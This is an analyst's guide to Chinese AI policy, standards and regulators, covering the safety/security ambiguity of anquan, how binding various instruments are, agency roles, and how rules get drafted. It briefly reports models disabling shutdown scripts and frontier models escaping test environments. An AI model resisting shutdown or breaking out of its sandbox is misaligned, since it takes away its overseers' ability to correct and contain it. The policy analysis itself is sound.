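# Chinese AI policy, standards and safety research: what a safety analyst needs to know

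## The Chinese terms and policy instruments an analyst must tell apart

The United States and China do most of the world's work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Chinese government has regulated some kinds of AI since 2022, starting with recommendation algorithms and then synthetic media and generative AI services such as chatbots. Communist Party bodies, ministries, standards committees and industry associations also issue plans, standards, guidance documents and company pledges in quick succession, and these far outnumber the rules.

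A safety analyst usually wants to know what Chinese rules require of developers, who could change those requirements, and whether Chinese researchers and officials share the concern about severe harm from advanced AI. Two early obstacles are that a single Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security", and that documents with similar titles differ greatly in legal force.

### Frontier risk, loss of control and open-weight models

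Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or humans losing control of it. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers increasingly publish such models, which Chinese policy documents generally call "open-source" (开源).

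Official texts use "loss of control" more loosely than this definition allows. The committee TC260 writes most of China's AI safety standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 wrote in 2025 of "loss of control over knowledge" about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists get this knowledge from a model, which is misuse. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. That description would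 fit an office agent that deletes the wrong files as well as more serious failures.

The stronger sense does occur. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts after a user told them to stop. But an analyst would learn very little from counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese documents.

### One word for safety and security

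Most of the confusion comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word blurs the distinction between extreme AI risks and much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to control over politically sensitive content. When the CAC first required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms, it aimed to stop the spread of forbidden content and protect certain economic and social rights. Catastrophic risk was still marginal in the policy debate at the time.

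The best-known example of 安全 being translated in different ways dates from July 2024, when the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. The resolution, the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), contains a short clause on AI (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The official English reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg (2024) reported plans for an "AI security supervision system". *AI Safety in China* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, points out that the official translation uses "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had written "security".

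That choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official translators rendered *anquan* in different ways. Within the same paragraph of the resolution, they used "safety" for food and drugs and "security" in "cybersecurity". For biology they used both words, translating a single Chinese term as "biosafety and biosecurity".

The clause's position is more informative. It appears in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological risks, while a separate part of the resolution covers generative AI content. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Later commentary was less consistent. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology"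 for large models. The clause therefore supports the claim that Party leaders see AI as a possible public hazard, but it doesn't show which hazard they mean.

The title 人工智能安全治理框架 is a second official phrase that has been translated with both "safety" and "security". TC260's own English version is called *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but the day after its release the State Council's English website carried Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes, in English, a Foreign Ministry spokesman who promised in a single sentence to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". When a conclusion depends on the English word, the analyst has to go back to the Chinese and see what sort of danger the surrounding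 text describes.

### How the Party directs the state

The Third Plenum resolution is a Party document with no legal force over companies, but it matters more than many documents that are legally binding. The Party runs its own hierarchy alongside the state's and places a group of senior officials, called a Party group, inside each major state body. These groups must carry out the Central Committee's decisions. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that the Party group of the national legislature's Standing Committee met the day after the plenum to study the resolution, and told the legislature's staff to advance the tasks the plenum had ordered. The resolution contains 300 reform measures with a deadline of 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

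Some offices belong to both the Party and state hierarchies and sign documents under either name. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body. It used its Party name when it issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

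### The ladder of instruments

State bodies can act on a Party decision through instruments that differ greatly in how binding they are. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia AI researcher Ng, arranges these instruments in layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary standards. The table divides the layers more finely. One of its examples, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is an "opinion", which the central government uses to set a direction for lower-level officials.

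| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Everyone within its scope | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental measures | One or more ministries or regulators, often with the CAC in the lead | Companies and services within their scope | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
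| Policy opinion or plan | Party centre, State Council or ministries | Officials; companies only indirectly | "AI+" Opinions of the State Council |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities, from a committee's draft | Companies within its scope | Labelling standard for AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities, from a committee's draft | Nobody, unless a rule or contract invokes it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) |
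| Technical document | A standards committee such as TC260 | Nobody by itself | TC260-003 |
| Industry pledge | An industry association and the companies that sign | Signatories, by reputation only | AI Safety Commitments |

The top two examples are general statutes that cover AI among many other things. A dedicated AI law has been slow to come. In May 2024 the State Council listed one as "under preparation". Two months later, according to Concordia AI, a legislative official signalled a preference for using existing rules flexibly and passing smaller pieces of legislation. The best-known AI-specific rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, are departmental measures.

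The ladder ranks instruments by the standing of their issuer, so in the middle a State Council opinion sits above a mandatory standard. For questions about compliance, that order should be reversed, because a developer breaks a rule by ignoring the standard but not by ignoring the opinion. The opinion can still affect developers indirectly, since officials who read it may write rules, fund projects or withhold support.

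Voluntary documents can also gain force from binding ones. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must register with the CAC and submit a safety assessment. Ng explains that these assessments largely follow a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The document is voluntary, but a company that wants its chatbot registered has good reason to follow it.

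A document's rank can also rise, so an analyst who checks it only once will soon be out of date. TC260 began turning that same technical document into a recommended national standard within months of publishing it. Outlook India reports that drafting of a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents had begun by September 2026.

### From the 2017 plan to 2026

The government has relied on different policy instruments at different times. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle between growth and control, in which leaders loosen the rules to help companies when they believe China is technologically behind and tighten them when they feel strong.

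They date the first period from the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, investment grew, and there was little regulation. From 2020 the leadership felt confident in Chinese AI, the economy rebounded to 8.4 percent growth in 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the lead. The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes (January 2023).

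OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, in a year when China's economic growth fell to 3.1 percent. The CAC still regulated as it had before, and in April 2023 it published a draft that would have required generative AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs. Scholars and companies objected, and the final measures of July 2023 were softer. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed them right after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures roughly indicates bureaucratic influence. The Third Plenum clause followed in July 2024 and the first TC260 framework in September.

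The current period began in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed close to the best American ones. In March 2025, regulators adopted labelling rules for AI-generated content, and the rules took effect in September. In August, the State Council published its "AI+" opinions on spreading AI through the economy, and in September TC260 released its second framework. The agent policy came in May 2026 and the third framework in September 2026.

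The cycle is a good way to remember the sequence, but it is less useful as a forecast because, as Singer and Sheehan explain, its two drivers now pull in opposite directions for the first time. Since 2025, technological confidence has been high while the economy has been weak. Events since their paper fit either half of the theory, with a campaign for faster adoption running alongside new duties for developers. The theory also rests on only three completed periods in eight years.

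### A hard case: the text called a "framework"

The third framework is a good test of the ladder because it resembles a regulation in many ways. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony of national Cybersecurity Week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The CAC hosts the text on its website, and the Foreign Ministry cited it the next day as evidence of China's efforts on AI governance.

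Readers often overestimate the framework's official status. The editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names "the Chinese government" as the issuer. Earlier editions have also been misdescribed. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the first edition as "enacted", which suggests that a legislature passed it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards liaison office in China, correctly credits the second edition to the committee, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a notice that appears to contain text pasted from a chatbot, credits it to the CAC and calls it "an updated set of rules".

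It belongs beside the technical documents, near the bottom. Concordia AI described the first edition as "not a formal standard", and Sheehan and Singer described the second as "not a binding regulatory document". The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television, in the interview that China Daily excerpted, that the third is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

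Given Wen's qualification, dismissing the framework because it isn't binding would be the opposite mistake. Four months after the first edition was released, TC260 published a draft list of standards to implement it. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks, one of that edition's main additions. Sheehan and Singer also count the labelling standards now in force among the framework's results. That example is less clear-cut, since the CAC would have needed technical standards for its own labelling measures anyway.

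The quickest way to check a new text of this kind is to look for a GB or GB/T number, a ministry's signature and a date of entry into force. The cover of TC260's third framework shows the committee's name and "September 2026". Its table of contents lists principles, risk categories, countermeasures and guidelines, but no chapter on penalties.

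## Party and state bodies that shape AI policy

The signatures on a Chinese AI policy show which agencies issued it, but not which leaders asked for it or which specialists worked out the technical details. This section distinguishes four kinds of power. Directing means setting goals and approving the main steps towards them. Coordinating means getting ministries with different interests to follow a common line. Regulating means writing and enforcing binding requirements. Supplying expertise means drafting standards, testing models or advising decision-makers.

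*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Sheehan wrote after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, describes these bodies in detail. Sheehan warns that the bureaucracy's turf wars are very hard for outsiders to understand and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The table is based mainly on his account and groups the bodies by the main power each uses in AI policy.

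| Body | Main power | Who is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Party commissions | Direct | Xi Jinping and other top leaders |
| State Council (the cabinet) | Direct | Premier Li Qiang heads it, under the Party centre |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulate | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (chair: Cai Qi) |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinate | State Council (Ding Xuexiang's portfolio) |
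| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Supply expertise | Central Science and Technology Commission (chair: Ding Xuexiang) |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Supply expertise; regulate industry | State Council (Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing) |
| Ministry of Public Security | Regulate, through the police | State Council |
| Ministry of State Security | Supply expertise on cyber threats | State Council |
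| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Coordinate AI diplomacy | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Ministry of Commerce | Regulate exports | State Council |

The right-hand column is simplified. Ministries under the State Council also report to a Party commission, and Sheehan notes that some official lines of control don't operate in practice and that some real ones aren't written down.

### Direction from the Party and the State Council

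A Party commission is a group of senior leaders who set policy for a field that several ministries share. Four of them matter for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has replaced Xi as chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi chairs the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, Li Qiang is its vice chair, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee (the Party's top leadership group), chairs the science and technology commission. The foreign affairs commission oversees diplomacy.

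The commissions seldom deal with regulatory detail. Nearly all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, according to Sheehan, but those bodies depend on the commissions and the State Council for political direction and approval.

The control of online content is an example of how this direction is passed down. In November 2025 the Politburo, the Party's wider leadership group, held a study session on "network ecosystem governance", the Party's term for policing what circulates online and how platforms behave. Xi called for a stronger "long-term mechanism" for it. *源清流清乾坤朗* (中国网信, 2026), a magazine review reposted by the CAC, points out that a similar phrase appears in the national five-year plan for 2026–30. A year after the session, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, set out in the Party journal *Qiushi* how to carry out Xi's instructions. His article,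 *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (庄, 2026), called for closer consultation between departments, joint enforcement and more responsibility for platforms. It also repeated Xi's warning that a party that fails the test of the internet will fail the test of staying in power.

The State Council directs AI policy through plans and meetings. It sent its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan; 国务院, 2017) to every provincial government and ministry with an order to carry it out. On 29 June 2026 its executive meeting heard a report on the state of AI. Wei (魏, 2026) reported in *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* that the meeting called for very large computing clusters, support for companies' basic research and faster commercial use. It also called for a safety supervision system that adapts over time and treats AI systems differently according to type and level of risk.

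The Central Committee's most recent plenum, in October 2026, focused on discipline within the Party, but it also set the next Party congress for the second half of 2027 (Xinhua, *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*, 2026). Congresses bring in a new leadership, so any of the people named above could have a different job by the end of 2027.

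### The CAC as regulator

The CAC leads the writing of the binding AI rules and enforces them. It relies on two bodies under it for technical work, TC260 and CNCERT (a cybersecurity coordination body). The two bodies jointly published the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

Developers deal with the CAC most directly when they register generative AI services. By 31 October 2026 companies had registered 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to 央视网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a notice on the state broadcaster's website. The CAC's local offices had recorded another 955 applications that call a model already on the register.

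Sheehan writes that the agency built this system mainly to control content, as with its earlier rules on algorithms. Zhuang is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, which suggests the same purpose.

Observers disagree about how far the CAC has moved beyond regulating content. Sheehan thinks its concerns have widened over roughly two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber attacks, the practical risks of agents and, in TC260's framework, loss of human control. Zhuang similarly says that his agency used to govern mainly information and now also governs data, algorithms, large models and agents. But at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin concluded that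 proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with officials.

Sheehan relies largely on published frameworks and standards, which show what the CAC and its committees are preparing to regulate, while Graylin's contacts described what regulators care about day to day. An agency can commission standards on loss of control while its staff spend most of their time on forbidden content, and the two accounts together suggest that this is roughly what is happening.

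The CAC's influence is also limited because it doesn't control the money or computing power that developers need. In 2023 it lost some of its power over data when the leadership created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the economic use of data. Until then the CAC had led on data, but had focused on restricting its use. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

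### The NDRC and its unannounced coordinating role

The NDRC has considerable power over public funding. Before 2023, its AI work was mostly building computing infrastructure, including a scheme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute". After ChatGPT's release, Chinese leaders apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries, according to Sheehan.

No official document announced this, so the claim depends on what people told analysts and on indirect evidence of varying quality. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC deputy head leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works.

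The order of signatures is one sign that the NDRC may coordinate AI policy. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI measures second, which became a pattern on key regulations, according to Sheehan. Trivium China, a consultancy, also listed it second, after the CAC and before MIIT, among the issuers of the May 2026 joint opinions on AI agents. But MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* put the NDRC third, behind MIIT and the CAC. Protocol could also explain much of the NDRC's high placement, because the State Council's standard list of ministries places it ahead of education, science and industry. An important ministry would probably sign near the top whether or not it coordinated the policy.

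The NDRC's lead on the "AI+" plan is stronger evidence. Sheehan reports that the NDRC is responsible for leading and coordinating the whole plan. In this 2025 document, the State Council asked every province and ministry to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. The plan also covers research, the supply of data, computing power and trained people, and support for open-source AI. Zhu's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* reports that, within days, the NDRC issued a roadmap with funding, reforms and measures against "disorderly competition". The NDRC was still publicly leading the plan in November 2026, when its officials told a news conference that AI+ would go further during the 2026–30 planning period, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

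AI+, however, is a programme for adoption. It shows that the NDRC can assign work to other ministries when the aim is economic growth, but it doesn't show whether the NDRC can settle a dispute over what a safety test should contain.

The NDRC has also begun to speak on AI governance. Zhou Haibing, an NDRC deputy head, presented China's record on AI when the government released a white paper on global governance in June 2026, according to Huang (黃, 2026) in *發改委：上海7月舉辦2026世界人工智能大會*. A month later, the NDRC and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation on AI, which covers eight areas according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). The full text, in 第一财经's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), includes an item on safety that proposes sharing information about cyber threats, cooperating on emergency response, preventing misuse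 and studying how to make AI more explainable and transparent. This item is more relevant to safety than AI+, but it is a single paragraph addressed to foreign partners and gives the NDRC no authority over Chinese developers.

In private conversations, contacts also told Sheehan and others that CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute, comes under the NDRC. If so, the NDRC is connected to safety testing as well as to growth.

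The evidence makes it likely that the NDRC coordinates AI development policy and has a say in regulation, but none of it shows the NDRC overruling the CAC. The NDRC has unusually good high-level connections. Ding's government portfolio includes it, He Lifeng used to run it, and its current head, Zheng Shanjie, is He's protégé. These connections don't show that it can overrule the CAC, and Sheehan says he doesn't know what the overlapping ties mean.

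### The science ministry after 2023, and the industry ministry

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the work on the 2017 plan and was probably its main author. The ministry's expert committees later wrote ethical principles whose language still appears in China's diplomatic proposals on AI.

In 2023 the leadership revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and housed its office in MOST, much as the CAC serves as the office of the cyberspace commission. This moved authority over science from a State Council ministry to a Party commission. Yin Hejun, the science minister, became head of the commission's office. MOST gave up peripheral work such as agricultural research and concentrated on strategic planning, reform of the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, which China has trouble obtaining from abroad.

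These institutional changes were public, but their effect on MOST's influence is less clear. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. Sheehan doubts that the parallel is exact, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating research money.

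The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) matters to AI safety mainly because it has access to top leaders. A MOST official who became convinced that models were approaching a dangerous capability could raise this with the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs. MOST's influence on domestic rules has become mostly indirect. It led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of research, including AI, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took the lead on the final regulation requiring them in 2025.

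MIIT is responsible for industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI regulations. Much of its influence comes from organisations under it, such as CAICT, a think tank and testing body, and several industry standards bodies. These organisations do technical work behind the regulations and test, evaluate and certify products. MIIT also leads its own policies, such as its opinions on AI in manufacturing, which accompany the wider AI+ plan and include unusually detailed appendices on using large models in industries such as aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors.

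MIIT therefore does more than provide "technical support", although that phrase fits its part in the CAC's rules. The CAC writes the rules for public chatbots and synthetic media, with MIIT's help. For AI used in factories, MIIT may well take the lead and the CAC assist.

### Police, intelligence, diplomacy and trade

The other ministries get involved in AI policy when a model affects their existing work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation. Sheehan reports that the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Public sources give very little detail about this testing, so the ministry's technical role is harder to assess than the CAC's or MIIT's.

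The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI affairs across the ministry, and the department's head holds the public title of "coordinator for AI affairs" (外交部人工智能事务协调员). The department coordinates only within the ministry and does not decide what Chinese developers may do at home. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, which could become important if the government restricts the release of Chinese models abroad.

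### Changes of post since Sheehan's map

Any description of these bodies goes out of date quickly. The State Council announces changes among deputy ministers in short notices, such as Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (September 2026). Between late May and the end of October 2026, these notices recorded changes among the deputies at all four main agencies.

| Agency | Left | Arrived |
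|---|---|---|
| CAC | Niu Yibing (September) | Zhang Yongjun (September) |
| NDRC | Liu Sushe (June) | Yue Xiuhu (June) |
| MOST | Chen Jiachang (June) | Zhang Guangjun (June) |
| MIIT | Zhang Yunming (May) | Yu Xiaohui (September) |

Xinhua's 25 May notice covers the departure from MIIT, its 5 June notice covers the departures from the NDRC and MOST, and its 26 June notice covers the arrivals at those two bodies. The National Data Administration also lost a deputy head, Chen Ronghui, on 30 October, Xinhua reported.

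None of these notices replaced the head of a main agency, but this is weak evidence that the heads are unchanged, because the legislature, not the State Council, appoints ministers. Zhuang was certainly still running the CAC on 1 December 2026, when the *Qiushi* article gave his titles. Sheehan's account from the middle of the year names Zheng as head of the NDRC and Yin as head of MOST.

The turnover at the NDRC may matter most. If one of its deputy heads does lead a working group on AI, Liu's departure could have changed who is in charge of coordination. Sheehan does not say which deputy head he heard about, and because the role was never announced, a change in who holds it might not be announced either.

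### A hard case: a model suspected of enabling cyber attacks

Within two weeks of each other in September 2026, two officials from different agencies described the danger that attackers could use a frontier model to repeatedly break into Chinese networks.

Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference on 1 September that advanced models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. She also cited frontier models that had escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six risks from AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he described AI as having made attacks cheaper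 and easier, and that he called for an AI safety supervision platform. In November, *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (Zhuang, 2026) added "autonomous intrusion" by agents to these official worries.

The case is easiest when a Chinese company offers the model to the public as a chatbot. The CAC has the clearest authority there, because the company had to register the service. CNCERT could help the CAC coordinate the technical response. The legal basis is less secure. The generative AI measures grew out of content control, so officials would probably combine them with the Cybersecurity Law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that general laws of this kind are the foundation for the narrower AI measures.

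Other agencies would want the same evidence. The police would use it to identify and arrest the attackers, and the Ministry of State Security would also have an interest if a foreign government seemed to be behind them. MIIT would be interested in the software flaws that the model had found, since rules from 2021 require companies to report vulnerabilities in their network products to MIIT within two days.

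The agencies' aims could easily conflict at this point. The CAC might want the service suspended at once, while the police might prefer to leave it running and watch the attackers. MIIT would want the flaws repaired, but an intelligence service may see value in keeping a flaw secret. The NDRC, which has an adoption plan to deliver, might object to shutting down a model that many businesses use. These conflicts are inferred from each body's mandate, as no public record describes such a dispute.

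Graylin and colleagues consider the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but they found little public evidence that it can require a private developer to hand over a model before release. An agency with legal authority over the developer would have to get access for the laboratory.

The case is harder if the developer has published the model's weights, because suspending the chatbot would no longer stop the attacks. The Ministry of Commerce might restrict later models through export controls. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced models. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that no one in government was pressing them to keep weights private. He suggests that the laboratories may not have known of the plan,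 that officials may have disagreed, or that the plan may have been narrower than a general requirement to keep weights private.

Chinese agencies have the least power over a foreign model that its developer never offered in China. Chen, the minister of state security, had such models at least partly in mind, since his examples were the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*. The CAC could not use registration against the developer. Chinese agencies could issue warnings and defend the networks at risk, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs could raise the matter with the developer's government.

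In press reports, neither Wang nor Chen named the agency that would lead a response. Chen's proposed platform could serve his ministry alone or be shared with other agencies. His article appeared in the same magazine that published Zhuang's, so it isn't strong evidence of an attempt to take over the CAC's responsibilities. If the agencies could not agree, the cyberspace commission would be a natural place to settle the dispute, because it covers the subject and Cai Qi has the rank to impose a decision. The NDRC seems less suited to this because its reported coordinating role, as far as is known, concerns policy rather than emergencies.

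## How an AI rule is made and who influences it

The contents of a Chinese AI rule can come from outside the agencies that sign it. One clause in the rules on recommendation algorithms goes back to a magazine article about food delivery workers, and the name of the deepfake regulation to a technology company. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes the process as a "policy funnel" and rejects the common assumption among foreign observers that Xi Jinping settles such details himself.

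### The policy funnel

The funnel has four layers. The first, which Sheehan calls "real-world roots", is the economic, social and technological conditions that create a need for new policy and limit what regulators can do. A new capability or business model often prompts new rules, as ChatGPT did for the 2023 generative AI measures. The second layer is the worldview of Xi and the Party, which determines whether officials see a problem and how they understand it. Xi has intervened personally in some economic decisions, such as cancelling the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group. As of 2023, Sheehan saw no sign of this in AI regulation, where Xi had set broad goals and left the details to others.

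In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about the problem and propose solutions. They must stay within political limits, but Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open because the questions were new and technical. In the fourth layer, the bureaucracy, the CAC brings a subject to the Party leadership for approval, writes a draft with help from experts at other institutions, and recruits other agencies to co-sign the final version.

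After the last stage of Sheehan's model, the CAC still has to formally publish a draft for public comment, then revise and adopt it. The legislature does not vote on measures of this kind. The official text of the deep synthesis provisions records that a CAC office meeting approved them on 3 November 2022 and that MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security agreed. The heads of all three bodies issued them on 25 November.

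The layers are only roughly in order. Sheehan stresses that proposals move back and forth between them, so the funnel is more useful as a list of influences to check than as a sequence of steps.

### Toutiao, face swaps and the first two rules

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) tests the model on the first two major AI rules. He picks out an unusual term or requirement in the finished text and looks for its earliest appearances in Chinese public debate.

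The term "algorithmic recommendation" traces back to Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012 and that had become China's most popular by 2016. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app simply matched people with what interested them and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied within weeks that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for what a newspaper put on its front page, but Toutiao used software to choose what readers saw.

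The government punished ByteDance well before it regulated recommendation algorithms. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked these algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app.

Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama. He removed it and apologised within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on faking people's likenesses. A face-swapping app called Zao became popular that August, and in November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video. Sheehan thinks these were probably a hurried response to Zao. The public argument had been mostly about copyright and actors'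 rights to their own faces, but a CAC official's published answers on the audiovisual rules (2019) presented deepfakes as a danger to political and national security. Officials had redefined the problem in the Party's terms, which is what happens in the funnel's second layer.

Meanwhile, the CAC was learning about the technology. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body led in practice by CAICT, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted an industry pledge, and wrote technical requirements for news recommendation. By 2020 those requirements had become a certification scheme, which gave outsiders an early view of the coming rule.

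Other groups then added their own concerns. A 2020 magazine article, drawing on research by labour sociologists, described how delivery algorithms exploited and endangered riders. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rule included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Companies also had some influence. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

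The CAC alone published the draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and four agencies signed the final version that December. The CAC published a draft rule on deep synthesis in January 2022, and three agencies signed the final version that November. These two cases are good evidence of outside influence because the borrowed words and clauses are distinctive. For example, the CAC used Tencent's term "deep synthesis", which it would not have needed if "deepfakes" had been acceptable.

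### The rule on human-like AI, from draft to final text

The interim measures on human-like AI interaction services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) apply to AI companions and similar products. Public alarm again helped prompt the rule. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, wrote during the consultation that reports of extreme incidents had hastened regulation. When the final rule appeared, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted a CAC official who mentioned growing concern about mental well-being, but also the services' benefits in education and elderly care.

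The government also had reasons to promote these products. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, point out that the State Council's 2025 "AI+" opinions called for faster development of companion apps. The CAC was therefore restricting a product that the State Council had just asked companies to build.

The CAC alone issued the draft for comment (2025) on 27 December 2025, with comments due by 25 January 2026. The final measures followed on 10 April and took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the final measures' five issuers as the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The table compares the draft with the final articles, which are taken from the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026).

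| Subject (draft article → final article) | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (2 → 2) | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work, study and research tools without it fall outside |
| Purpose of supervision (3 → 3) | Includes "prevent abuse and loss of control" | Drops the phrase |
| Encouraged uses (6 → 6) | Culture and companionship for the elderly, once the provider has fully demonstrated safety | Adds childcare and support for particular groups; asks only for "orderly" expansion |
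| Content of training data (10 → 11) | Must reflect core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture | Must have lawful sources and meet the requirements of core socialist values |
| Users in crisis (11 → 13) | A human takes over the conversation if a user states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help; serious financial loss also counts |
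| Emergency contacts (11 → 12) | Required from minors and elderly users at registration | Providers must ask users in general for age and a guardian or emergency contact |
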